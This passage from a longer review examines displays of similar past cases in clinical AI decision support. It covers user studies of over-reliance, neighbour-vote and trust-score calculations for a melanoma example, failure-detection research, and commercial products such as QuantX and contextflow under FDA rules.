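
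Judging one prediction at a time encourages people to look for reasons to agree with it. Kim and colleagues therefore also showed four predictions together, each with its explanation, and asked which was right. People chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% by guessing. This task resembles a neutral display, which also puts rival answers side by side. But both tests included only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so they don't show whether people could find the right answer when the model's first choice was wrong.

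The workers and the models often disagreed about which images were similar. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. Kim and colleagues also report disagreement for ProtoPNet, but the evidence is weaker. The published P-values are consistent with correlations computed from only ten points, and one of those correlations was moderately strong in the direction of agreement.

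*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity, arguing that their answers are unreliable. It also objects that *HIVE* separated the prototypes by class and hid the strength of each match, although many of these models weigh all their prototypes together. Someone who could see that the best match was weak might have doubted a prediction that looked plausible without the score. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in their pilot tests found the full explanations overwhelming, and a busy clinician might well feel the same.

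People valued the explanations anyway. They wanted the alternative model to be, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would give up the explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They also rated their understanding of the method lower after learning how well they had done.

### Closest neighbours or typical ones

If the nearest cases are too convincing when the model is wrong, a system could show more typical cases instead. Ford and Keane tested this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script their participants were unlikely to know. If a network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 6, an ordinary search within the predicted class finds the 6s that look most like this 4, which makes the error harder to see than if the system showed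 typical 6s.

Their method first builds an average image for each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images. It then identifies the areas of the image that matter most for recognising that digit. To choose examples, it scores each training image of the predicted digit by how far it departs from the average in those areas:

*L* = *ρ* Σᵢ ‖*M*ᵢ ⊙ (*N* − *P*)‖²

*N* is the training image, *P* is the average image and *ρ* is a constant, which they set to 1. Each *M*ᵢ is a mask that keeps one important area and sets every other pixel to zero, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has three pixels, the average is (1, 0, 1) and a single mask keeps only the first two. A training image of (1, 0, 0) scores 0 because it differs from the average only in the third pixel, which the mask sets to zero, while (0, 0, 1), which differs in the first pixel, scores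 1. The display shows the three images with the lowest scores.

As written, this formula uses the query only through the digit that the network predicts, so the method selects typical examples of that digit rather than cases similar to the query. In tests, the selected images were farther from the query than ordinary neighbours were (average distance 6.87 versus 4.92) but closer to the average for the predicted digit (4.14 versus 5.55).

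Ford and Keane recruited 98 people online. Each judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with three examples beside each image. One group saw ordinary neighbours and the other saw typical ones.

| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right predictions (5 = correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Share of predictions judged properly | 65% | 70% |
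| Share misjudged | 21% | 17% |
| Time per prediction | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of wrong predictions and left their ratings of right ones practically unchanged. A display meant to support overriding should have this effect, although the improvement is small. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups found the examples more helpful when the prediction was right, so when a clinician complains that the examples are unhelpful, the examples might sometimes have exposed an error.

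This method might work less well in medicine. An unusual melanoma may look quite unlike a typical one, so a clinician who sees only textbook melanomas might reject a correct suggestion. Digits vary less, and the ones that the network read correctly were probably fairly typical already. The ChestAId results are consistent with this concern, since physicians who saw an example of the suggested diagnosis did worse when the advice was right than those who saw boxes. A display could include both the closest case and a typical one, which would show how convincing the match is and how unusual the patient would be if the suggestion were right. None of these experiments tested such a display.

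### How people decide to override

Asking people to think aloud as they work can show why they reject a suggestion, which counts of right and wrong answers don't. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) did this with 26 people, most of whom had technical jobs and experience with AI. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each made 16 judgements alone and then repeated them with the AI's predictions, of which ten were right and six wrong.

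For half of the 16, the AI's prediction came with the two most similar past cases, each shown with its true answer and what the AI had predicted for it. For the other half, participants saw which features had influenced the prediction. Copying the nearest case's true answer would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions, so participants had to do more than read the labels.

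Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer. One participant, who knew that truck drivers can earn good money, ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used their knowledge of which features matter to find fault with the explanation. For example, a participant might decide that a retrieved person was not really similar to the person being assessed because they had different kinds of job. Still others judged a particular prediction unreliable because of what they understood about the AI's limits.

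The past cases helped participants in three ways. They were separate from the case being judged, so participants could form their own opinion before looking at them. Highlighted words in a biography were harder to ignore, and one participant said the highlighting made them "think less". The past cases also gave participants new information about which features go with which answers. The display included the AI's predictions for those cases, so participants could see when it had been wrong about similar people.

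Chen and colleagues found that past cases reduced over-reliance compared with feature explanations, and that people shown past cases did better than people alone or the AI alone. Feature explanations increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. The results are encouraging, but each participant saw only three wrong predictions with past cases, for a total of 78 answers. Thinking aloud may also have made people more careful than usual. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples promoted appropriate reliance less than feature explanations did.

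Their display also showed what the software would have predicted for each similar past case, whereas most similar-case support shows only the confirmed diagnosis. If the software had mistaken two of the five most similar moles for melanomas, a dermatologist would have a reason to distrust its suggestion of melanoma for the current patient, even if all five photographs looked like convincing matches. Developers could easily add these predictions, provided the software had not been trained on those cases, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

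### What carries over to clinicians

The experiments with lay people show how a display can reveal or hide an error, and those lessons probably apply to clinicians. Close matches from the predicted class can make a wrong answer look plausible to anyone, and typical cases or rival diagnoses can make it look less plausible. The rate at which lay people noticed errors may not apply to clinicians, because it depends partly on prior knowledge. Kim and colleagues deliberately prevented their participants from using such knowledge, whereas Chen's participants relied on it heavily to overrule the AI. A pathologist who knows which features separate two tumours should learn more from a mismatch than someone comparing birds of unfamiliar species.

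Expertise is not enough, though. Most of the ChestAId participants were radiologists, and the group still did badly after wrong advice. Clinicians may also not realize that an example has influenced them, just as they may not realize that a remembered patient has.

The frequency of errors may not carry over to practice either. ChestAId was wrong in a quarter of cases, the AI in Chen's study in three-eighths, and the network in Ford and Keane's study in half. A clinician using a good system might see wrong suggestions much less often and become less watchful. But she could also learn the system's weaknesses over months of use, which an experiment lasting an hour or a few days can't measure.

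### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that experiments like these can miss what makes AI useful to clinicians. They point out that a doctor may follow part of a suggestion, or take an idea from it, without accepting or rejecting the whole. Experiments also tend to give the AI an artificial role, usually as a second opinion at a fixed moment, and to reduce a doctor's work to the one task the AI performs. Clinicians may also find unplanned uses for the AI, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

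Their most direct challenge is to studies that count a clinician as misled by wrong advice, including the skin cancer experiment with falsified probabilities. These studies don't measure what happens next. A wrong diagnosis might lead the doctor to order a test or schedule an early follow-up appointment that reveals the real problem. This objection is fairly strong for displays of similar cases, which a clinician can use like a reference book. Five similar cases with the wrong diagnosis might still remind her of a disease to rule out, but a reliance score would not reflect that benefit.

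Better measurements can answer part of the objection. Nicolson and colleagues recorded how far each clinician moved toward the model's estimate, so partial reliance counted as partial. The sonographer in the example, who changed her estimate from 30 weeks to 28 when the model's was 24, moved a third of the way. Researchers could also ask what the doctor would do next, and count a wrong diagnosis followed by the right test differently from one followed by no test. Sivaraman and colleagues favour changes of this kind rather than abandoning measures of trust and reliance, and they accept that appropriate reliance is essential when an error-prone system performs a task on which lives depend.

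Their argument about later tests is also much weaker when the wrong suggestion is reassuring, because a doctor who accepts that an X-ray is normal has little reason to order the test that would reveal the mistake. One ChestAId patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and the wrong advice was that the X-ray was normal. Of the 48 physicians who saw that advice, 38 got the diagnosis wrong.

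## Calculating when to accept or reject the suggested outcome

A doctor deciding whether to order a test needs to know how likely the disease is and how much harm missing it would do. She can't determine either from five labelled photographs of past cases, but the system that retrieved them also has the distance between each past image and the new one, and the number of votes for each diagnosis. These could help her estimate how likely the disease is.

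Suppose the dermatologist's five neighbours are one mole at distance 1 from her patient's lesion, two melanomas at distance 2 and two melanomas at distance 4. (The figures are invented and the units arbitrary.) Four of the five are melanomas, so the suggested outcome is melanoma. The case base is half melanomas and half moles, but in her clinic only 5% of the lesions she looks up are melanomas.

### Agreement among the neighbours

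The simplest signal is the share of neighbours with the suggested diagnosis, here 80%. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, also give a version that counts closer cases more heavily. They built a display of similar past transactions for bank analysts and weighted each neighbour by 1 divided by its distance *d*:

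weighted share = (sum of 1/*d* for neighbours with the diagnosis) / (sum of 1/*d* for all neighbours)

For the lesion, this gives (½ + ½ + ¼ + ¼) / (1 + ½ + ½ + ¼ + ¼) = 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The share falls because the mole is the closest case. An identical image would have a distance of zero, so Weerts and colleagues replace zero with a very small number, which gives that case most of the weight. In a hospital archive, a near-identical image may well be an earlier image of the same patient.

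Weerts and colleagues also warn that a model may treat two similar-looking cases very differently. If a fraud model first splits payments at $10,000, two payments just above and below that amount look almost the same but go down separate branches. The researchers therefore tried matching transactions by how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. In simulations of an analyst who followed the weighted vote, this matching often worked best. They also recommend showing past cases with unverified labels in a separate colour.

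### Correcting for how common the disease is

An 80% vote does not mean an 80% chance of melanoma in this clinic, because melanomas are far more common in the archive than among her patients. The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Four melanomas to one mole gives odds of 4. The archive's own odds are 0.5/0.5, or 1, so lesions that look like this one are four times as common among melanomas as among moles. Multiplying by the clinic's odds gives

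4 × (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.5/0.5) = 0.21

Odds of 0.21 correspond to a probability of 0.21/1.21, or about 17%.

Counting lesions gives the same result. Among 1,000 lesions in her clinic, 50 are melanomas and 950 are moles. If 40% of melanomas and 10% of moles look like this lesion, that makes 20 melanomas and 95 moles, so 20 of the 115 similar-looking lesions, or 17%, are melanomas.

The correction can also raise the probability. If melanomas make up 5% of the archive and 20% of cases at a specialist clinic, a single melanoma among five neighbours gives odds of 0.25 × (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.05/0.95) = 1.19, or a probability of 54%. A dermatologist at that clinic who followed the majority label would dismiss a lesion that is more likely than not to be melanoma.

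The calculation assumes that melanomas and moles each look the same in the archive as in the clinic, that the labels are right, and that the lesion is one or the other. It also assumes that the 5% rate applies to the lesions for which she uses the system. If she searches only when a lesion already worries her, the rate may be 20%, and the answer becomes 50%. She also cannot count her own impression of the photograph as separate evidence, because the software used the same photograph. She can adjust the starting rate for facts the photograph doesn't show, such as recent growth.

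Five neighbours are also a small sample. If they were independent draws from all the lesions that look like this one, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of melanomas would be 28% to 99.5%, or 2% to 91% after correction for the clinic's melanoma rate. With 40 melanomas among 50 neighbours, the corrected interval would narrow to about 9% to 32%, but the fiftieth neighbour may hardly resemble the patient's lesion.

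A unanimous vote of five melanomas and no moles gives infinite odds, which no correction can reduce. One common remedy is to add an imaginary case of each diagnosis before counting. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, and the corrected probability is 24%. Four out of five becomes five out of seven, which lowers its corrected probability from 17% to 12%.

### From a probability to a biopsy

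At 17%, the dermatologist should doubt the label, because the lesion is probably a mole. She should not necessarily leave it alone. Suppose missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as taking a needless biopsy. If *p* is the probability of melanoma, a biopsy does less expected harm when

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. At 17%, skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of about 3.5 units, compared with 0.8 for taking it. She should take the biopsy, although about five in six such biopsies would find a harmless mole.

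The probability estimate can change without changing the decision. The 12% estimate and the weighted vote's 7% both lead to a biopsy. At the original 17%, she would decide against a biopsy only if a missed melanoma were less than about five times as bad as a needless biopsy. If two of the five neighbours were melanomas, the probability would be about 3%, and she could reasonably leave the lesion alone.

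The 4.8% threshold is slightly below the clinic's own rate of 5%. By this weighting, a typical lesion she looks up would qualify for a biopsy before she saw any neighbours, so they can change her decision only by lowering her estimate of the risk. The main danger here is therefore that misleading benign neighbours lead her to skip a biopsy the patient needs. The factor of 20 is a judgement about harm that cannot be left to the software, and another clinic or patient might choose a different factor.

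### Distance and the trust score

The trust score compares how close the lesion is to each diagnosis. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The nearest mole is at a distance of 1 and the nearest melanoma is at a distance of 2, so the trust score for "melanoma" is 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning, because another diagnosis has a closer match. In this example, the vote favours melanoma but the trust score favours a mole.

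Before calculating the trust score, Jiang and colleagues remove a chosen fraction of the most isolated cases in each class, since these may be outliers. They measure isolation by each case's distance from its tenth-nearest neighbour of the same class. Suppose the close mole is removed because it looks like a melanoma and unlike other moles. If the next mole is at a distance of 6, the trust score rises from 0.5 to 3, and now supports the suggested diagnosis instead of warning against it. That is an improvement if the mole was mislabelled, but if the label was right, the software has discarded the best evidence that her patient's lesion is also a harmless lookalike.

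The score also depends on the mix of cases in the archive, since a diagnosis with more cases is more likely to have a close match by chance. Weerts and colleagues add that novices may struggle to interpret a number with no upper limit, and that experts can't check the reasoning behind a single score.

Neither the vote nor the trust score can show that the archive holds nothing like the patient's lesion. If every distance were ten times as large, the vote would still be 80%, the weighted vote 60% and the trust score 0.5. Detecting a lesion unlike any in the archive requires a limit on the distance itself. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) contrasts two rules for when a past case applies to a new one. Under the first, the nearest case in the archive always applies. Under the second, a case applies only if it lies within a set distance, so the software can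 report that no past case applies.

A developer could set the limit from the distances between archived lesions and their own closest matches. A limit of 3 excludes the two farthest melanomas, leaving two melanomas and one mole, and the corrected probability becomes about 10%. But a disease missing from the archive can still resemble archived cases. For example, a rare cancer that looks like a mole will lie close to archived moles and trigger no warning.

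| Signal | Value for this lesion | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours | 80% melanoma | The archive's mix differs from the clinic's, or there are few neighbours |
| Share weighted by closeness | 60% melanoma | A duplicate or mislabelled case is very close |
| Trust score for melanoma | 0.5, a warning | One unusual case is closest, or two diseases look alike |
| Distance to nearest case | 1, within the limit of 3 | A missing disease resembles an archived one |

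### How well the signals detect errors

Jiang and colleagues compared the trust score with the classifier's own confidence score. On five standard datasets with fairly few features, the trust score better identified both correct and incorrect predictions. On pictures of digits and everyday objects it gave little or no improvement, and on the hardest set, with 100 classes, the result was essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. These results are discouraging for medical images, which resemble the picture datasets more than the ones with few features.

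The trust score's mathematical guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests. Under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable diagnosis. If some melanomas look exactly like moles, even that classifier will miss them, and the score may still be high.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) reports the most relevant medical test, a comparison of nine confidence scores on six sets of images, including colon tissue, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. One was the trust score, and another used the distance from an image to the centre of each class in the embedding space. None of the other scores consistently beat the baseline, which was the probability the network gives to its chosen diagnosis. Scores that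 were better at recognising unfamiliar images were not reliably better at catching mistakes on familiar ones.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also found that the network's plain probability performed best overall in a large comparison. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) extended the finding to a range of realistic causes of failure in biomedical images. In three of its four tasks, many errors went undetected even with confidence scores.

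These experiments tested signals about a classifier's prediction rather than a neighbour vote, but the findings probably apply to neighbour votes too, since both depend on the same embedding. A developer who wants to warn clinicians about doubtful suggestions should therefore start with the network's own probability, which many displays of similar cases omit. Distances and votes may still be worth showing because clinicians can look at the cases behind them.

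Bernhardt and colleagues also explain why a confidence score can be good for finding errors but inaccurate as a probability. They simulated two models that made identical predictions. The first model's confidence values matched its true chance of being right, while the second's were all squeezed into the range from 90% to 100%. Both sets of values ranked the predictions in the same order, so they separated right from wrong equally well, with an AUC of 0.82. A clinician needs only this ranking to choose which suggestions deserve a second look, but the second model's values would be useless for comparison with the 5% biopsy threshold, which requires accurate probabilities.

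### When all the neighbours share a misleading feature

Suppose the four melanomas all came from one hospital that photographs skin under a bluish lamp, and the patient's photograph happens to have a similar tint. The network may have matched the photographs by their tint. The vote would still be 80%, the distances would still be short, and the network's own probability might also be high. These signals all come from the same embedding, so their agreement adds little reassurance.

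If the software retrieved the melanomas only because of the tint, they provide no evidence about the lesion, and the best estimate returns to the clinic's 5%. The 17% was wrong because the calculation assumed that the resemblance was related to the disease. No formula applied to the same distances can detect this error. Besides naming each case's hospital, the software could repeat the search without that hospital's cases. If the melanomas disappeared from the results, the clinician would have good reason to distrust the first vote.

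### Physicians who saw the neighbours' labels and distances

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) asked 14 physicians to think aloud while they judged a model that sorts single heartbeats from ECGs into four types. The display showed how many similar past heartbeats belonged to each type, how similar each one was to the patient's heartbeat, and their traces overlaid. Physicians could also alter the patient's heartbeat and watch the model's output change. For comparison, they used a display of the features that most influenced the model's output.

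With the feature display, physicians often abandoned their first assessment and accepted wrong predictions after looking for something in the trace to justify the model. With the neighbours, they could examine why the vote was split. Sometimes the traces were ambiguous, and sometimes the neighbours differed in ways that suggested the model had not learned the right pattern. Physicians cannot distinguish these situations from a percentage alone. Ambiguity is a reason for another test, while a badly trained model is a reason to ignore the vote.

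The model was right about 98.3% of heartbeats overall but only about 70% of those in the two rarest types, one of which made up 0.8% of the data, so overall accuracy would be a poor guide for a physician looking at one of these rare heartbeats. The display also didn't correct for disease frequency or show a trust score. The findings come from what 14 people said and did as they worked, so they don't establish how often seeing similar past cases leads physicians to override a wrong prediction.

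### Making the clinician think first

Since no signal reliably identifies wrong suggestions, a designer may try to change how people use the AI's suggestions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help users understand the AI and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist, a pause or a request to rule out an alternative.

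*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

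| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse after wrong advice than people with no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of answers were right with the simple designs and 67% with forcing, so forcing probably also led people to reject some correct advice. It could still be worthwhile in medicine if following wrong suggestions is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones.

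People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. The small differences in preference and trust between the two kinds of design were not significant, but across the experiment, people performed best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by satisfaction survey might therefore choose a version that leads clinicians to accept more of the AI's errors.

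Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. This holds for the stricter measure, getting both the ingredient and its replacement right after wrong advice. That rate rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. For the ingredient alone, the gains were 21 and 17 points respectively, so the difference between the groups may be modest. They differed more clearly in their preferences, as only people high in the trait significantly preferred the simple designs to forcing.

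Replacing carbohydrates is very different from diagnosing cancer, and results in a clinical setting are less promising. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Making a judgment before seeing the advice takes little effort, but the spine X-ray study that used this approach had no comparison group that skipped the step.

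### Comparing diagnoses and stating a difference

Another rule is to use a neutral display, which would show the dermatologist the mole at a distance of 1 beside a melanoma at a distance of 2. She would see at once that the closest match contradicts the majority, which she might miss in a row of four melanomas and a mole. If the distances were printed underneath, she could calculate an unfiltered trust score from the display alone. The display would not show the vote, so to use the biopsy threshold she would need the software to supply a probability corrected for her clinic.

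A designer could also require the clinician to name a difference between her patient and the closest case before she accepts the suggestion. This resembles ruling out an alternative, but none of the experiments described here tested it with similar cases. Differences that don't matter to the diagnosis can make clinicians doubt correct advice, as may have happened with ChestAId, so it might be better to ask whether the difference would change the diagnosis. A smoother border might change it, for example, but a different position on the back would not.

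Writing down the differences would also be useful later. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses "contestability" to mean a pathologist's ability to challenge an output, for example by overriding a suggested cancer grade, recording the disagreement and triggering a review. Over time, a hospital could compare these records with biopsy results and learn which differences had indicated a wrong suggestion.

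### Adjusting past cases for known differences

The software could estimate how much a difference matters as well as name it. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, borrowed this idea from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the price of a similar one. In their example, the similar house sold for $600,000. Reducing its floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, raising its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the city centre adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $570,700. An AI model supplies each amount, and the display changes one attribute at a time so that the user can question any step.

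Zhang and colleagues asked 330 online participants to estimate house prices or salaries from one to four past cases, and to give a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Participants made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges with step-by-step adjustment than with unadjusted cases or two simpler methods. Two or three cases worked best. In an earlier trial, some people found the full table overwhelming and usually kept the steps hidden.

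The method suits decisions that depend on listed attributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest adapting it to probabilities such as disease risk, but they do not propose it for matching images by eye. For the lesion, software could adjust for a past patient's age, but it could adjust for a ragged border only if someone had recorded it. One property professional they interviewed objected that the intermediate houses are hypothetical and have no market price. Intermediate patients would likewise have no biopsy result.

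More seriously, the same model makes all the adjustments. If its estimate of how age affects melanoma risk is wrong, it will shift several past cases in the same wrong direction. The adjusted cases may then agree closely, and a clinician could take that agreement as a reason for confidence.

All these rules take time, so a busy clinic is unlikely to apply them to every lesion. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most demanding designs for decisions where they would probably help. A clinic could use the signals to choose those decisions. In the dermatologist's case, the conflict between the vote and the closest match would be a sensible reason to hide the labels until she had recorded her own diagnosis. But if the signals miss as many errors as the medical image tests indicate, many wrong suggestions would appear without any such prompt, and clinicians might come to assume that suggestions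 without one are safe.

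## Use in hospitals and the rules on human oversight

Companies already sell software that shows clinicians similar past cases. Regulators' records describe what these products do and where companies may sell them, but a listing doesn't mean that any hospital in that country uses the product.

### Products on the market

QuantX is a program for radiologists who read breast MRI scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in July 2017, and its entry in a US device register, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, lists it as in commercial distribution. The radiologist marks a lesion, and the software measures its shape and how it takes up contrast dye, then combines the measurements into one number, the QI score. The radiologist can then choose the score or any one measurement and see the past lesions with the closest values. According to FDA's *De Novo Summary DEN170022*, the software shows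 45 of these lesions and does not require a minimum similarity.

Those 45 lesions may match the patient's in roundness, for example, but differ in everything else. Innolitics' *QuantX*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA record, lists 652 lesions from 2008 to 2014 in the case base, so each search shows about 7% of them. If the patient's lesion has an unusual value, many of the 45 may have values far from it. The display includes a histogram of known lesions, which could reveal this problem by showing the patient's lesion at the edge. The FDA notes that the QI score is not a probability of malignancy and is used only to organise the past cases.

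The labels in QuantX are better supported than those in many archives. According to Innolitics, each diagnosis is based on a biopsy or, if there was none, on at least a year of follow-up with a negative scan. In the reader study that supported the authorisation, 19 radiologists read 111 cases, and their AUC rose by about 0.05 with the software. QuantX also provides a score and a histogram, so the similar cases may account for only part of the improvement.

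Breast Companion, a program for breast ultrasound, searches a reference library for the seven lesions most similar to the patient's. According to Innolitics' *BREAST COMPANION SOFTWARE SYSTEM*, it then calculates a score from a weighted average of their ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast lesion looks. A radiologist who reads only the score won't learn whether the seven lesions had similar ratings.

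In Europe, the Austrian company contextflow sells SEARCH Lung CT, which finds past scans that resemble a region of the patient's lung. beudamed's *contextflow SERACH Lung CT*, a copy of an entry in the EU device database, describes the software as content-based image retrieval and lists one version as on the market in three countries. beudamed lists another version in 12 countries. The software also marks suspected abnormalities, suggests possible diagnoses and links to literature and known pitfalls. Like the Siemens product in the reader studies, it therefore combines similar cases with reference material. A broader contextflow product offers the same kind of search and also detects and measures lung nodules automatically. beudamed's *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT* lists it in 17 countries.

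RevealAI-Lung is a borderline example of decision support based on similar past cases. It compares a lung nodule with a database of nodules whose outcomes are known, according to contextflow's *RevealAI-Lung CE Mark*, but its output is a number called the Malignancy Similarity Index. A clinician who sees only this index has no past nodules to compare with her patient's. *RevealDx Receives MDR Certification for RevealAI-Lung* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reported that the product was certified under European device law.

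These records contradict Spada and colleagues, who write that no commercial CBIR system exists for clinical radiology. They may mean a general search engine for a hospital's whole archive, whereas each of these products covers either the breast or the lungs. Their broader point, that few clinicians use image search, is more plausible. They cite a survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported using AI, but say these tools mainly detect, classify and report findings. They know of no search tool in widespread diagnostic use even in pathology, where SMILY and a similar search engine, Yottixel, showed that the method was feasible.

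### Evidence from routine use

The public evidence of hospital use comes largely from the seller, contextflow. It has published a report on why the Medical University of Innsbruck chose SEARCH Lung CT for routine work, and another in which staff at LUMC, a Dutch university hospital, describe using contextflow's software inside their image archive. In other contextflow material, a German hospital, the Evangelisches Klinikum Niederrhein, explains why it uses the program for cancer patients. AuntMinnie's *4DMedical acquires contextflow to expand into European lung imaging* describes the company's products as already deployed across Europe. These sources are reasonable evidence that some radiologists can use similar-case support in their daily work, but very weak evidence that their diagnoses have improved, because a company is unlikely to publish a report from a disappointed customer.

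The claims about patients also have little support. For RevealAI-Lung, contextflow advertises an 18% reduction in false positives and says a 45% increase in early diagnosis is "possible", citing a paper from 2022. Even if both figures are right, they concern a malignancy score, not a display of past cases.

The European database entries list a product's risk class, market status and countries, but not how often radiologists accept or reject what it shows them. The third phase of Spada and colleagues' four-phase research plan includes prospective studies at several hospitals, and the fourth includes pilot deployments with continuous monitoring. In May 2026, they evidently considered both still to be done.

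An override rate would be hard to define for these products, because a radiologist who looks at several similar scans and candidate diagnoses and then closes the window hasn't rejected anything in particular.

### What makes deployment difficult

Radiologists read scans in a picture archiving system, and using a search tool outside it slows them down. To connect their system to a hospital in Santiago, Chile, Sotomayor and colleagues needed software to receive images and messages in several formats, a service to remove personal data, and a server to store the results under standard medical codes. They note that such projects need local staff who know these standards. Health professionals who answered their questionnaire expected the system to be highly useful, but they were judging its potential.

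The size of the embeddings is another problem. The Chilean system's embedding has 264,192 numbers for each slice of a scan, slightly more than the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 slice, so an index of this kind could take up as much space as the archive it searches. Spada and colleagues recommend shorter embeddings and approximate search, which avoids comparing the query with every archived case but may miss the closest one.

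Building the collection of past cases takes the most work. A hospital may have millions of scans, but a radiologist's report is only an interpretation, so somebody has to confirm each diagnosis by linking the scan to a biopsy, a laboratory result or the patient's later course. According to Spada and colleagues, a main reason image search has remained in research is that large collections with confirmed diagnoses and follow-up are hard to build.

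Retrieval systems also raise privacy problems because they show clinicians real patients' images. Removing names may not protect someone with a rare disease and unusual anatomy, particularly if the archive is small, and a series of scans over several years makes the patient even easier to recognize. Clinicians most want precedents for rare diseases, so the most useful cases are among the riskiest to display. Hospitals can train a shared network without pooling their scans, a method called federated learning, but Spada and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct images from the updates the hospitals exchange. Federated learning also does not settle whether one hospital may show its patients' images to another hospital's staff.

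Some privacy protections remove information that clinicians need. Anonymising software often deletes scan dates, so clinicians cannot see how fast a disease progressed, although some methods keep the intervals between scans. Hiding the hospital's name would remove the best clue that the past cases resemble the patient's image because of a shared stain or scanner. Replacing the name with a code, such as "Hospital A", might preserve this clue with less risk to privacy.

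A case base also becomes outdated. The QuantX cases that the FDA reviewed ended in 2014, and scanners have changed since then. Adding new cases can change which neighbours a query returns. Replacing the network requires recomputing every embedding, because distances between embeddings from different networks have no useful meaning. Two clinicians who search with the same image a year apart may therefore see different cases and reach different conclusions. Clinicians could improve the ranking by marking which results were relevant, but Spada and colleagues caution that this could build those clinicians' biases into the system.

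### US guidance on reviewing the basis of a recommendation

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the four criteria it interprets are part of the statute. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

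- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

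Image search fails the first criterion. The FDA counts pathology and dermatology images as medical images, along with ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. Its examples of devices include software that produces a prioritised list of possible diagnoses based on the size, shape or appearance of an abnormality in an image. The dermatologist's program is therefore a device, even if it explains its matches well.

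Spada and colleagues say that ranked reference cases fall into a regulatory "gray zone" because US and European rules are written mainly for tools with a yes-or-no output. There is little doubt that the FDA regulates image search, since it authorised QuantX with its similar cases nine years ago. It is less clear what evidence a maker should provide, because researchers have no standard measure of whether retrieved cases are relevant.

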